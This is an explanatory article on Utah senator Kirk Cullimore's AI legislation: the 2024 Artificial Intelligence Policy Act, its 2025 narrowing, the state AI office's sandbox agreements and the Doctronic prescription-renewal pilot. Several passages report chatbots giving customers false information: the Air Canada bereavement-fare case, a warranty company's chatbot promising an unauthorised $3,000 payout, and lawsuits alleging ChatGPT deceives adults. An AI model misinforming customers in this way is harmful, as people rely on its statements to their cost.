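# Kirk Cullimore and Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act

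## Cullimore and the law Utah passed in 2024

Kirk Cullimore, a lawyer and Republican member of the Utah Senate, was the chief sponsor of Senate Bill 149, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act. Enacted in March 2024, it was one of the first American state laws on how private businesses use generative AI. The act makes businesses responsible for what their generative AI tells consumers and, in some settings, requires them to disclose that customers are dealing with a machine. It also created a state AI office that can relax rules for companies testing AI products. The act placed almost no requirements on the companies that build AI models, a choice Cullimore has since defended.

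Voters first elected Cullimore to the Utah Senate in 2018 and he took his seat the next year, according to Ballotpedia's *Kirk Cullimore*. When SB 149 passed he was assistant majority whip, a junior post in the Republican leadership, and in January 2025 he became majority leader. In November 2026 he conceded his race in District 19 to the Democrat Shana Anderson, as KSL's *Cullimore concedes Utah Senate race to Democrat* reported, and his term ends on January 1, 2027. Senate Republicans have chosen new leaders, including Evan Vickers as the next Senate president, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘We’ve got to do a better job’* (2026).

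Before SB 149, Cullimore sponsored the Utah Consumer Privacy Act, according to the bill history in the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 227 Consumer Privacy Act* (2022). The act lets residents see and delete some of the personal data that businesses hold on them and opt out of certain uses. Like SB 149, it was mild. Keir Lamont, a lawyer at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, wrote in its *Utah Consumer Privacy Act Passes State Legislature* that the act contained "significantly fewer privacy protections than leading state frameworks." Cullimore also helped write Utah's rules meant to protect teenagers on social media.

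Generative AI is software that produces new text, speech or images after training on very large collections of examples. A chatbot built this way composes each answer as it goes, so the business running it can't know in advance exactly what it will say to a customer, and some of what it says will be wrong. State consumer protection law, which is much older, bars businesses from deceiving their customers. In Utah, the Division of Consumer Protection, part of the state's Department of Commerce, enforces it. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), the final text of SB 149, reprints the state's existing list of deceptive sales practices, which include passing off used goods as new, advertising a fake going-out-of-business sale and telling a customer that something needs repair when it doesn't. The list doesn't mention programs, but none of the practices on it depends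 on whether a person or a program does the talking.

### Cullimore's reasons

Cullimore explained the bill to a House committee on February 20, 2024, alongside Margaret Busse, who ran the Department of Commerce. "In Utah, we believe government should have a light touch," he said, according to *Utah brings gen AI into consumer protection realm with bill passage*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He added that the state wanted to encourage innovation.

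The slides for that hearing, the Utah Legislature's *Utah’s Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), list attracting innovative companies as the first aim, with protecting consumers from harms such as deception, fraud and threats to their data further down. Their only argument for restraint is the line "We can't regulate what we don't understand." On this view, the state should forbid what it already knows to be wrong, mainly deceiving customers, and study the rest before writing rules for it.

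Cullimore made the argument more fully at a public forum the Monday after the governor signed the bill. He argued that government always reacts to the private sector on technology, and said "that's actually a good thing." But he also admitted, according to KSL's *State leaders don't want to get 'behind the ball' on artificial intelligence*, that government "got behind the ball" on online privacy and social media, and that society was now living with the results. These views are slightly in tension, and SB 149 was his attempt to accommodate both. It set a few rules immediately and assigned an office to study the technology, so that later rules might arrive sooner and be better informed.

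### How the bill passed

The minutes of the Senate and House committee hearings record no objections to the bill. At the Senate Business and Labor Committee on February 8, speakers from the Salt Lake Chamber, the hospital system Intermountain Health and several AI companies supported it, according to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes Senate Business and Labor Standing Committee* (2024). The committee, which included Cullimore, approved the bill 6 to 0. The House committee heard mostly from people who ran AI companies, along with a professor from Brigham Young University, and approved it 7 to 0, according to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2024). David Barney, chief executive of the startup ElizaChat, testified in favor at both hearings. Neither set of minutes lists a group representing consumers, whom the act was meant to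 protect.

The floor votes were just as lopsided. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), the official bill history, gives them as follows:

| Date (2024) | Step | For | Against | Absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 12 | Senate, second reading | 22 | 0 | 7 |
| February 13 | Senate, third reading | 26 | 0 | 3 |
| February 28 | House, third reading | 73 | 0 | 2 |

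The two chambers spent at most about twenty minutes combined on floor debate and voting, according to the timestamps in that history. The bill's only amendment corrected a section number. Jefferson Moss, the House sponsor, told colleagues that the bill "strikes a balance" between protecting consumers and strengthening the state's AI industry, according to *Utah House approves AI disclosure, creates regulatory lab in sweeping bill* (2024), Citizen Portal's machine-written summary of the debate.

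Cullimore introduced the bill in January 2024. Governor Spencer Cox signed it on March 13, and it took effect on May 1, which gave businesses seven weeks to comply. Some news reports wrongly date the law to 2023.

### What the act requires

Most of the act's duties apply only to generative AI, which it defines as a system that is trained on data, interacts with a person by text, audio or visual communication, and produces unscripted, human-like output with "limited or no human oversight." Davis Wright Tremaine's *Utah Enacts Consumer Disclosure Requirements for Businesses Using Bots and Generative AI* (2024) calls this definition very broad but notes that it excludes algorithms that merely recommend products. It presumably also excludes a phone menu that plays recorded lines. It is less clear whether the definition covers an AI that drafts replies for an employee to read and approve. That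 looks like more than "limited" oversight, but the act has no test for how much is enough.

A business that breaks one of the statutes the Division of Consumer Protection enforces cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the false statement, carried out the act or helped with it. The committee slides gave the example of a firm that hires an AI consultancy to generate advertisements on the fly. If one shows a prohibited likeness of a famous person, the consultancy can't blame the software. Stuart Levi, William Ridgway and their co-authors at the law firm Skadden advise companies to treat a chatbot's statements like those of their own employees (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2024), in *Utah Becomes First State To Enact AI-Centric Consumer Protection Law*).

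A business that uses generative AI to deal with someone must clearly and conspicuously disclose the AI if that person asks. This applies to any activity covered by the division's statutes, which include ordinary consumer sales and data privacy. In the slides' example, someone gets a text message from the outdoor retailer REI with a financing offer and wonders whether a human sent it. If asked, the AI must answer honestly. The act does not specify how a customer has to phrase the question. Levi and colleagues point out that many people will ask the chatbot itself, so a business has to build a system that recognizes different phrasings. They doubt that a link to the terms of use would be a sufficient answer.

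**Upfront disclosure.** Stricter rules apply to regulated occupations, which are jobs that require a license or state certification from the Department of Commerce. These include nurses, pharmacists, dentists, mental health counselors, accountants and engineers. They must prominently disclose the AI even if no one asks, aloud at the start of a spoken conversation and by electronic message before a written one. A hypothetical example in the slides was a licensed mental health company offering an AI tool to potential clients at a public school.

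The IAPP and Levi and colleagues both described this duty as also covering material produced by generative AI, but the final text mentions only interactions. On that wording, a clinic must notify patients who talk to its chatbot, but not patients who receive a leaflet written by AI. A separate sentence clarifies that nobody may use generative AI to offer a licensed service without meeting the requirements of the occupation, so a company can't avoid the licensing rules for therapists by disclosing that its therapist is an AI.

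The division's director can fine a business up to $2,500 for each violation of the act. The division can also sue, and a judge may impose fines of the same size, order the business to stop, and make it give up money it earned through the violation. The judge can direct that money to the people harmed. Anyone who defies an administrative or court order faces a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. Consumers cannot sue under the act themselves.

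These amounts are small for a large company, but lawyers at the firm Wiley warned in *Utah Adopts New AI Disclosure Law* (2024) that they could add up if charged per violation. The act does not define what counts as a single violation. If the division counted each conversation as one, a clinic whose chatbot held 1,000 conversations without a notice could owe up to $2.5 million.

The act added a section to the criminal code under which a person may be found guilty of an offense committed with the aid of generative AI, or of one that the person "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes" the AI to commit. The Wiley lawyers saw a close resemblance to a rule Utah already had for drones. Orrick's *Utah AI Laws Require Consumer-Facing Disclosures Starting May 1* (2024) explains that SB 131, a companion law from the same session, also let judges treat the knowing use of AI as a reason for a harsher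 sentence.

The least noticed change was to how Cullimore's own privacy act treats synthetic data, which algorithms or statistical models generate. An example is a set of invented patient records with the same overall patterns as real ones. SB 149 classes synthetic data as "deidentified data," which the privacy act does not treat as personal data, so the rights to see or delete personal data don't apply to it. Orrick thought regulators had already been leaning this way. The drafting is generous to business, though, because the final text attaches none of the conditions that apply to real records. To treat those as deidentified, a company must take steps to prevent anyone from tracing them to a person, promise publicly not to try, and bind whoever receives them to the same terms. The remaining protection is the definition of synthetic data, which excludes data that still contains personal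 data.

### What the act leaves out

SB 149 sets no requirements for training an AI model, whatever its size. It does not require developers to get a license, test a model before release or report accidents. The only testing and reporting duties fall on companies that volunteer for the learning laboratory, the AI office's program for studying AI, in the hope of getting a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract that relaxes some rules for them. The act also does not address biased decisions about jobs or loans, a subject other states were taking up at the time.

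Greenberg Traurig's *Utah Enacts First AI-Focused Consumer Protection Legislation in US* (2024) contrasted SB 149 with the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament adopted on the day Cox signed the Utah bill. The law firm observed that Utah's law, unlike the European one, had little effect on how companies develop AI. It regulated the end use of a finished product. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC, 2024), a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, praised Utah for placing responsibility on the people who use a general-purpose AI model and not on its original developer, and it based a model bill on SB 149.

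The act also applies to a developer that offers its own chatbot directly to Utah consumers, because the developer is then a business using generative AI to interact with them. It would have to answer honestly when asked. That duty comes from running the chatbot, and building a model creates no duty under the act.

### How much of it was new?

Lawyers writing that spring mostly agreed on what the act required but disagreed about how much it changed. Brandon Reilly, a partner at Manatt, told the IAPP that Utah had taken a simpler route than other states by clarifying that existing laws apply to generative AI. "It's really just defining the worst potential uses of AI," he said, meaning the uses that might break the law anyway. *Utah Legislature Passes Private Sector AI Bill* (2024), on Husch Blackwell's blog Byte Back, similarly described the bill as adding AI to statutes Utah already had. But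 Tony Caldwell of Snell & Wilmer told the Cybersecurity Law Report for *Examining Utah’s Pioneering State AI Law* that the law "goes quite a bit further than any existing law."

Reilly looks mostly right about the liability rule. Even before 2024, Utah could probably have pursued a store whose chatbot promised a warranty that didn't exist, and a judge would have been unlikely to accept that the chatbot was to blame.

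The best reply is that a large company had just tried that argument. Jake Moffatt booked an Air Canada flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death, relying on the airline's chatbot, which had wrongly indicated that Moffatt could claim a bereavement fare afterwards. Moffatt sought $880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* (2024). The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, as the lawyer Barry Sookman recounts in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The ruling came out on February 14, 2024, the day after SB 149 cleared the Senate.

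The defense had come up in a real case, but it failed even though no special statute barred it. This suggests that Utah's rule shortens disputes more than it changes their results. The rule would not have covered a case like Moffatt's anyway, because Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, a private claim, and the rule applies only to the statutes that the Division of Consumer Protection enforces.

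Utah's sales law also requires that a business act "knowingly or intentionally" to commit one of the listed deceptive practices. A shop whose chatbot invents a discount could concede that the AI is no excuse and still argue that nobody at the shop knew. A court might reject that argument as a rewording of the forbidden defense, but the text of SB 149 doesn't settle the question. This gap matters because accidental falsehoods are the kind chatbots are most likely to produce.

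Caldwell's view fits the disclosure rules much better. California's 2018 law on bots, as Greenberg Traurig notes, applies only when someone uses a bot with the intent to mislead people about what it is, in order to sell them something or sway their vote. Utah's rules applied regardless of intent. A business had to answer honestly when asked about its use of AI, and a licensed professional had to disclose it without being asked. These duties were new, and they fell on small firms as well as large ones. Cullimore moved to narrow them in February 2025 after deciding that his first attempt went too far, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah lawmaker looks to rollback ‘onerous’ AI regulation for these businesses* (2025).

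## How the disclosure rules were narrowed in 2025

Cullimore introduced SB 226, a rewrite of his disclosure rules, on February 4, 2025, nine months after the originals took effect. Ten days later, he told the Senate Business and Labor Committee that the 2024 law was "a little broad" and too "onerous" for small businesses, such as salons and barber shops, that don't deal with sensitive information, The Salt Lake Tribune reported. He still wanted a strict rule for health care, finance and legal advice, where he said "the consumer should know upfront that they're dealing with AI."

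The 2024 law required most businesses to disclose their use of AI only when a customer asked, though some press accounts, including the Tribune's, implied that every business had to disclose it unasked. Only regulated occupations had to disclose it upfront. Salons came under this stricter rule because Utah licenses barbers and cosmetologists, so on paper a hairdresser had the same duty as a psychologist. KSL's *Bill to cut cosmetology training hours passes committee, sparks barber concerns* describes the licensing system.

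SB 226 met as little resistance in committee as the first bill. The Senate committee approved it 5 to 0 (Utah State Senate, 2025) and a House committee approved it 7 to 0 (Utah House of Representatives, 2025), with three members absent each time. Governor Cox signed it in late March, and it took effect on May 7.

### What SB 226 changed

The final text of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) repealed the 2024 disclosure section and replaced it with a new chapter.

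SB 226 narrows the 2024 definition of generative AI to systems "designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer." *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Polk, gives AI-written appointment confirmations and reminders as an example of what the definition no longer covers.

The duty to disclose on request now applies only to a supplier dealing with someone in a consumer transaction. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the old wording could have covered dealings between businesses or with employees, and the new wording also excludes sales of securities and insurance.

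The customer's question must now be "a clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether the other party is a human or an AI. "Am I talking to a real person?" would plainly count, but "Who is this?" might not. The change eases the Skadden lawyers' worry about varied phrasings, but it makes the customer responsible for asking clearly.

SB 226 also dropped the requirement to answer that question "clearly and conspicuously." Burgher Gray's *The New Frontier of Consumer Protection Law* (2024) had criticized the 2024 law for not explaining what those words meant, a problem the deletion resolved for disclosure on request.

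People in regulated occupations must now disclose AI use upfront only if the interaction is high-risk. An interaction is high-risk if it involves collecting sensitive personal information, such as health, financial or biometric data. It is also high-risk if the AI gives personalized advice or information that someone "could reasonably" rely on for a significant personal decision, including financial, legal, medical or mental health advice. The division can add categories by rule.

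The statute joins these two conditions with "or," so either is enough. Davis Polk describes them as if both had to be met, as does *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (Gluck, 2025), a summary for the Future of Privacy Forum. The law is noticeably broader than these summaries suggest. A therapist's chatbot that only takes down a new patient's symptoms is collecting health data, so it needs a notice even if it gives no advice.

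The high-risk category matters only for regulated occupations. An ordinary company whose chatbot gives medical advice doesn't have to give upfront notice under SB 226, though it still can't practice medicine without a license. Law firms also appear to be exempt from upfront notice, even though the definition of high-risk mentions legal advice, because lawyers are licensed by the Utah Supreme Court rather than the Department of Commerce.

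SB 226 added a safe harbor that the 2024 law lacked. The division cannot bring an enforcement action over the disclosure rules if the AI clearly and conspicuously states, at the outset of the interaction and throughout it, that it is generative AI, that it is not human, or that it is an AI assistant. The statute requires disclosure both "at the outset" and "throughout", but Gluck's summary presents them as alternatives, and a company that relied on the summary could lose its protection. A permanent label beside the chat window would probably satisfy "throughout". SB 226 also lets the division write rules on which forms of notice qualify.

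The protection covers only the disclosure section. A shop whose chatbot carries a label and then invents a warranty gets no help from it.

The wording of the rule that a business cannot blame its AI for a violation did not change in 2025. The rule may still cover less than before, because it depends on the new definition of generative AI. For instance, the advertising software in the 2024 committee slides doesn't obviously simulate a conversation with a consumer, as that definition requires. The advertiser would probably still be liable under ordinary consumer law, so the practical effect is likely small.

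The maximum fine stayed at $2,500 per violation. SB 226 added that breaking the disclosure rules also violates the general ban on deceptive practices in Utah's sales law. Unlike the list of specific deceptive practices that follows it, that ban does not require the business to have acted "knowingly or intentionally," so a business can't defend itself by saying it didn't know its chatbot was presenting itself as human.

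### How the bill itself changed

SB 226 became narrower as it moved through the legislature. In the version published on February 4, any financial, legal, medical or mental health service automatically counted as high-risk. The final text lists those services under personalized advice, so a chatbot that gives every patient the same general information about flu shots and collects no health data may not count as high-risk. The earlier version also kept the requirement that disclosure on request be made "clearly and conspicuously."

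On February 25, Cullimore proposed an amendment that would have narrowed the rules further, to cover only advice that "is intended to be relied upon" for significant decisions. The business's intention would then have mattered more than whether a customer could reasonably rely on the advice, and a business might have avoided the disclosure duty by adding a line reading "for information only." The final text keeps "could reasonably be relied upon."

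### Three chatbots under both laws

Suppose that in Utah a hair salon uses a generative AI chatbot to book appointments, a therapist uses one to discuss patients' anxiety with them, and an online shoe shop uses one to answer questions about orders. Each chatbot has 40 conversations in which it never says it is an AI and the customer never asks whether it is one.

| Chatbot | Upfront disclosure under the 2024 law | Upfront disclosure since May 7, 2025 | Maximum fines, 2024 law | Maximum fines since |
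| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salon | Yes, if booking is part of the licensed service | No, unless it collects sensitive data | $100,000 | $0 |
| Therapist | Yes | Yes | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Online shop | No | No | $0 | $0 |

The $100,000 figure is 40 times $2,500. It assumes that each conversation counts as a separate violation, which neither the 2024 law nor SB 226 settled. If the division treated the missing notice as a single violation, the maximum would be $2,500.

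The salon is the hardest case because both versions apply to AI used "in the provision of regulated services," and it isn't clear that booking a haircut is part of providing one. If booking isn't part of the service, the salon never owed upfront disclosure, and Cullimore was fixing a problem that a clarifying sentence could have solved. If it is, SB 226 lifts the duty, but perhaps not completely, because a chatbot that takes a card number to hold the appointment is arguably collecting "financial data," which the law doesn't define. The division would probably not press that reading, since it would defeat the bill's purpose.

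Little has changed for the therapist, although HB 452, a separate 2025 law on mental health chatbots, may add duties. The 2024 law put the upfront disclosure duty on a "person" providing licensed services, a word that in legal drafting normally includes companies. SB 226 puts it on an "individual," which usually means a human being. The therapist clearly has the duty, but a clinic that owns the chatbot could now argue that it has no such duty.

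The shop doesn't have to disclose that its chatbot is AI until a customer asks. If one of its 40 customers had clearly asked whether they were talking to a human, and the chatbot had dodged the question, the shop could owe up to $2,500 under either version of the law. The shop probably also collects financial data, but that doesn't change its disclosure duty because selling shoes doesn't require a license from the Department of Commerce.

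All three could avoid the risk by labeling the chatbot from start to finish.

### The sunset date

SB 149 set a sunset date of May 1, 2025, for part of the 2024 law. Two Cullimore bills, SB 226 and SB 332, moved that date to July 1, 2027. SB 332 did nothing else, as the text of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) shows. Both bills allowed the new date to take effect as soon as the governor signed, provided two-thirds of each chamber had voted for the bill, presumably because the old date fell six days before new laws would ordinarily take effect.

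The sunset date applies only to Chapter 72 of the state's commercial code, which contains the AI office and its learning laboratory. The current disclosure rules have no expiry date, and neither did the 2024 rules, which were also outside that chapter. The code uses the name Artificial Intelligence Policy Act only for Chapter 72, but lawyers and journalists use it for the disclosure rules as well. Davis Polk, for instance, uses one abbreviation for both and then reports that the repeal date has moved, so a reader could easily conclude that the disclosure rules expire in 2027.

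The disclosure chapter, which SB 226 numbered 75, is now Chapter 77. Its current text, in the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), differs from the 2025 version only in cross-references. A 2026 law revised the AI office's powers but not its sunset date, according to the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026).

In April 2026, the Utah Legislature's *2026 Interim Sunset Reviews* (2026) still listed Chapter 72 for repeal on July 1, 2027, among the provisions that expire without a committee review. The office will therefore close unless lawmakers vote in their 2027 session to keep it. Cullimore will not vote on it because his term ends on January 1.

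### Was the narrowing justified?

The best argument for SB 226 is that if every licensed business must disclose its AI, customers may learn to ignore the notices, even at a clinic, where they matter. Few people would make a worse decision because they didn't know software had booked their haircut. Davis Polk recommended Utah's focus on risk as a helpful precedent for other states.

The argument from cost is weaker. In the Tribune's account Cullimore gave no figure for what the 2024 rules cost a salon, and a line of text at the top of a chat window costs almost nothing. SB 226 removed that notice requirement for salons but kept the duty to disclose on request, which is arguably more demanding because the chatbot has to recognize the question and answer it truthfully every time. A cautious salon owner would then use the safe harbor, which means posting the notice that SB 226 was supposed to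 make unnecessary and keeping it visible throughout the conversation.

The main objection to the narrowing is that disclosure on request protects only people who already suspect they're talking to a machine. KSL's *Utah lawmakers bolster AI consumer protection laws* describes Robert Brown, a Utah homeowner with a broken air conditioner, who had no such suspicion. He asked his home warranty company for a payout and received a message agreeing to $3,000. When the money didn't arrive, he called and learned that the message came from a chatbot the company had been running for about a week. The company paid after the station's reporter contacted it.

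A warranty company would probably have owed Brown no upfront notice under the 2024 law either, so his case doesn't count against SB 226 in particular. But it shows how little the remaining duty helps someone who has no reason to ask. A notice might have prompted him to confirm the offer by phone. He most needed the company to honor its promise, though, and the liability rule helps more with that than any disclosure. "'The chatbot did it,' is not going to be an excuse," Katie Hass, the director of the Division of Consumer Protection, told KSL.

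Davis Polk noted that Hawaii, Idaho, Illinois and Massachusetts were considering bills that would require a prominent notice whenever a reasonable user might mistake the chatbot for a human. Utah's test instead depends on the business's license and the subject of the conversation. The alternative test would exempt an obviously automated booking tool and would probably have covered Brown's warranty company. It fits the purpose of a disclosure rule better than Utah's does, although it is vaguer, and small firms would have had to guess whether it applied to them.

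### Enforcement

As of December 2026, no enforcement action under either version of the disclosure rules appears to be public. The closest case is a lawsuit that the division and the state filed on June 30, 2025, against Snap, the company behind Snapchat. It includes claims about the app's chatbot, My AI, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025). But Dunphey (2025) reported in *Utah sues Snapchat, claiming its features keep kids addicted* that the suit accuses Snap of violating the state's sales practices and consumer privacy acts. The privacy act is Cullimore's law from 2022.

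Other states are also relying on older laws. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes attorneys general using consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising statutes against AI products. In October 2026 at least eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults, according to WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). The article does not name Utah among them.

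The lack of cases is weak evidence that Utah businesses comply, although the safe harbor makes compliance easy. Hass invited consumers who feel deceived by a chatbot to file a complaint, but customers who never learn that they were talking to one won't know to complain.

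## The AI office and its testing agreements

In a regulatory sandbox, the state temporarily relaxes a law that hinders a company's product and supervises while the company tests it. The state sees the results before deciding whether to change the law for everyone. Utah opened a sandbox for financial technology in 2019 and one for businesses in general in 2021. The general sandbox was still running in September 2025, when its managers briefed a legislative committee, according to minutes from the Utah Legislature (2025). Jefferson Moss, the House sponsor of SB 149, was one of the presenters and by then headed the governor's economic development office.

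SB 149 created a sandbox for AI and paired it with a research program. The AI office sets a learning agenda, a short list of AI topics to study, and can consult companies, universities and other agencies about it. Under the 2024 text from the Utah Legislature, any participant in the learning laboratory that used AI in Utah, or wanted to, could apply for a regulatory mitigation agreement. It had to show the office that:

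- it had the technical skill to develop and test the product responsibly
- it had enough money to meet its obligations during the test
- the product offered potentially substantial benefits to consumers that "may outweigh" the risks of relaxed enforcement
- it had an effective plan to monitor and minimize those risks
- the test was suitably limited in scale, scope and duration.

The test on benefits is easy to pass, since a company only has to show that benefits might exceed risks.

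Each agreement had to specify the safeguards, the relief granted and the limits on use, such as how many users there could be and where. Relief could mean time to fix a violation before any penalty, or a smaller fine. Every law that the agreement didn't expressly waive or modify still applied. The office could remove a company at any time for any reason. An agreement lasted at most 12 months and could be extended once for 12 more. Before November 30 each year, the office had to report its findings and recommended laws to the legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee.

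### Mental health chatbots and HB 452

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy opened in mid-2024 under Zach Boyd, a mathematics professor on leave from Brigham Young University, and chose mental health chatbots as its first subject, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare*. People were already confiding in these programs, which fell outside the rules for therapists. The office's *Policy Work* page says that "nothing required a chatbot to say plainly that it was not a person." That is a little overstated, because SB 149 already required disclosure on request.

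The office surveyed licensed professionals, held a listening tour and convened panels. About 5% of Utah therapists reported that AI had harmed a client, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024), a set of slides for lawmakers. The slides don't give the number of respondents or define harm, so the figure is hard to interpret. The office proposed privacy and advertising rules for chatbots, confirmation that clinicians may use AI but remain responsible for care, and a safe harbor for developers who accept human oversight and outside audits.

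The office signed its first regulatory mitigation agreement on December 2, 2024, with ElizaChat, whose chief executive had testified for SB 149 at both hearings. The company was building an app to support the mental wellness of teenage students. If the app held conversations that legally require a therapist's license, ElizaChat would have 30 days to correct the problem, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. The company also needed a protocol for referring severe cases to trusted adults. TechBuzz (2024) reported that consumer protection law still applied.

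Lawmakers passed HB 452, sponsored by Moss and Cullimore, in the session that opened the following month. It requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is AI before a user first accesses its features, at the start of any conversation after a gap of more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. Its supplier may not sell or share users' identifiable health information or what they type, with some exceptions, such as when a health care provider requests health information with the user's consent. Mondaq's *Utah Enacts AI Amendments Targeted at Mental Health Chatbots and Generative AI* notes that the law excludes programs with only scripted output, such as guided meditations. HB 452 also limits targeted advertising and contains a safe harbor for developers.

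This law fills the gap SB 226 left for unlicensed companies, because it applies to mental health chatbots whether or not anyone behind them is licensed.

ElizaChat's test can't have contributed much, though. The office had its three proposals ready by the time it signed the agreement, and the legislature acted within months. The main contributions came from the survey and the panels, which didn't require relaxing any rules.

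### The agreements so far

By December 2026 the office had signed regulatory mitigation agreements with at least seven companies.

| Company | What its AI does | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ElizaChat | Supports teenage students' mental wellness | Signed December 2024 |
| Doctronic | Renews prescriptions for chronic conditions | Began October 2025 |
| Dentacor | Reads dental X-rays so that hygienists can make some diagnoses | Approved by March 2026 |
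| Legion Health | Renews some psychiatric prescriptions | 2026 |
| August AI | Renews prescriptions | Announced October 2026 |
| Nolla Health | Diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams for it | Announced October 2026 |
| Expect Fitness | Assesses patients and plans pelvic floor therapy | Announced October 2026 |

The office also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health in October, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). In *Healthcare AI*, a set of undated slides for the state medical board, the State of Utah asks for help evaluating about 40 more proposals.

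All seven companies work in health. The sandbox is open to any field, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that medicine is among the most heavily regulated activities in the state, so AI products face more rules there. Dentacor is one example. Boyd told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that AI may now read X-rays well enough to shift some diagnosis from dentists to hygienists.

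The October agreements go further than the earlier ones because Nolla's AI can start a treatment. It may prescribe only creams and other topical drugs, and only to adults whose acne isn't severe. At first, two independent Utah physicians must approve every prescription. Before the company can apply for lighter review, the AI's decisions must match physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must not miss any condition that should have ruled out a prescription.

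### Doctronic and the medical board

Doctronic's agreement has drawn far more attention than the others. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company's chatbot asks patients about their medication and medical history, checks a national pharmacy database, and either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. The chatbot went live in December 2025, according to Deseret News (2026). The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries, including treatments for blood pressure, diabetes and thyroid conditions, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*. The chatbot can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't change the treatment, start a new one or handle controlled substances.

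Human review is meant to shrink in three phases. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a clinician checks each renewal soon after the AI issues it. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample.

Utah law restricts prescribing to licensed professionals. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that supports the sandbox, points out that most pharmacy laws also assume a physician personally approves each renewal, so a pharmacist who filled an AI's order could be breaking the rules. Utah's agreement with Doctronic relaxes these requirements. It can't waive federal law, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the Food and Drug Administration had signaled it didn't plan to intervene. Patients can still sue for malpractice, and each prescription is issued under a physician's name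 and license. Doctronic must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or insure itself.

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The launch had surprised the board, according to Constantin, and its members feared that the AI would authorize refills without the clinical oversight they require. The advocacy group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that a renewal can depend on whether the patient's condition has changed, a lab test is overdue or a newly added drug interacts with the old one. If so, a renewal is a new medical decision, even if most renewals turn out to be routine.

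An analysis in JAMA Health Forum by Michelle Mello of Stanford was more favorable. It found meaningful guardrails, but also unresolved questions about accountability and little evidence gathered before launch, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The medical board slides list Mello as a member of the office's healthcare advisory group.

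The state answered the board the next day and refused to suspend the program. Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the head of professional licensing, wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. They added that the AI must screen for side effects and drug interactions and escalate complex cases. They described the board's role as advisory and noted in a footnote that such letters may only come out of public meetings. According to the office, Doctronic argues that automating routine renewals will free doctors' time and reduce delays for patients.

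The reply addresses the danger to patients in April 2026 well, but it does much less to address the board's main worry, which was what would happen once physicians stopped approving each renewal. It also shows a limitation of the first phase, which provides little evidence of how the AI would perform alone as long as a physician signs off on everything.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, no one had reported a serious safety incident to the office after about three months. Doctronic analyzed the cases where the AI and its supervising clinicians disagreed, and rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did "not yet have robust evidence on benefits" because it had scheduled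 most measurements of benefits for later phases.

The later slides for the medical board report, without giving figures, that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the AI erred toward caution. Too much caution is safer than too little, but each unnecessary referral to a doctor uses up some of the time the program is supposed to save.

The office has tightened the terms. Doctronic could originally move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of 1.3 for each of about 190 drugs. Each group of medications now needs 250 of its own. This is a big improvement, but 250 is still a small sample. Even if physicians found no dangerous errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 1.2% (using the rule of thumb for 95% confidence, three divided by the number of cases).

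The office also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list. Butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, should probably never have been on it, because the drug can be habit-forming and the office had told the public that the AI would not handle "controlled or addictive substances."

Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's December article *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the pilot as still running, which implies that the office extended it.

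### HB 320

In 2026, Cullimore carried HB 320, a bill that revised the office's powers, in the Senate. Representative Paul Cutler sponsored it in the House, which passed it 69 to 0, according to the Better Utah Institute. The bill took effect on May 6.

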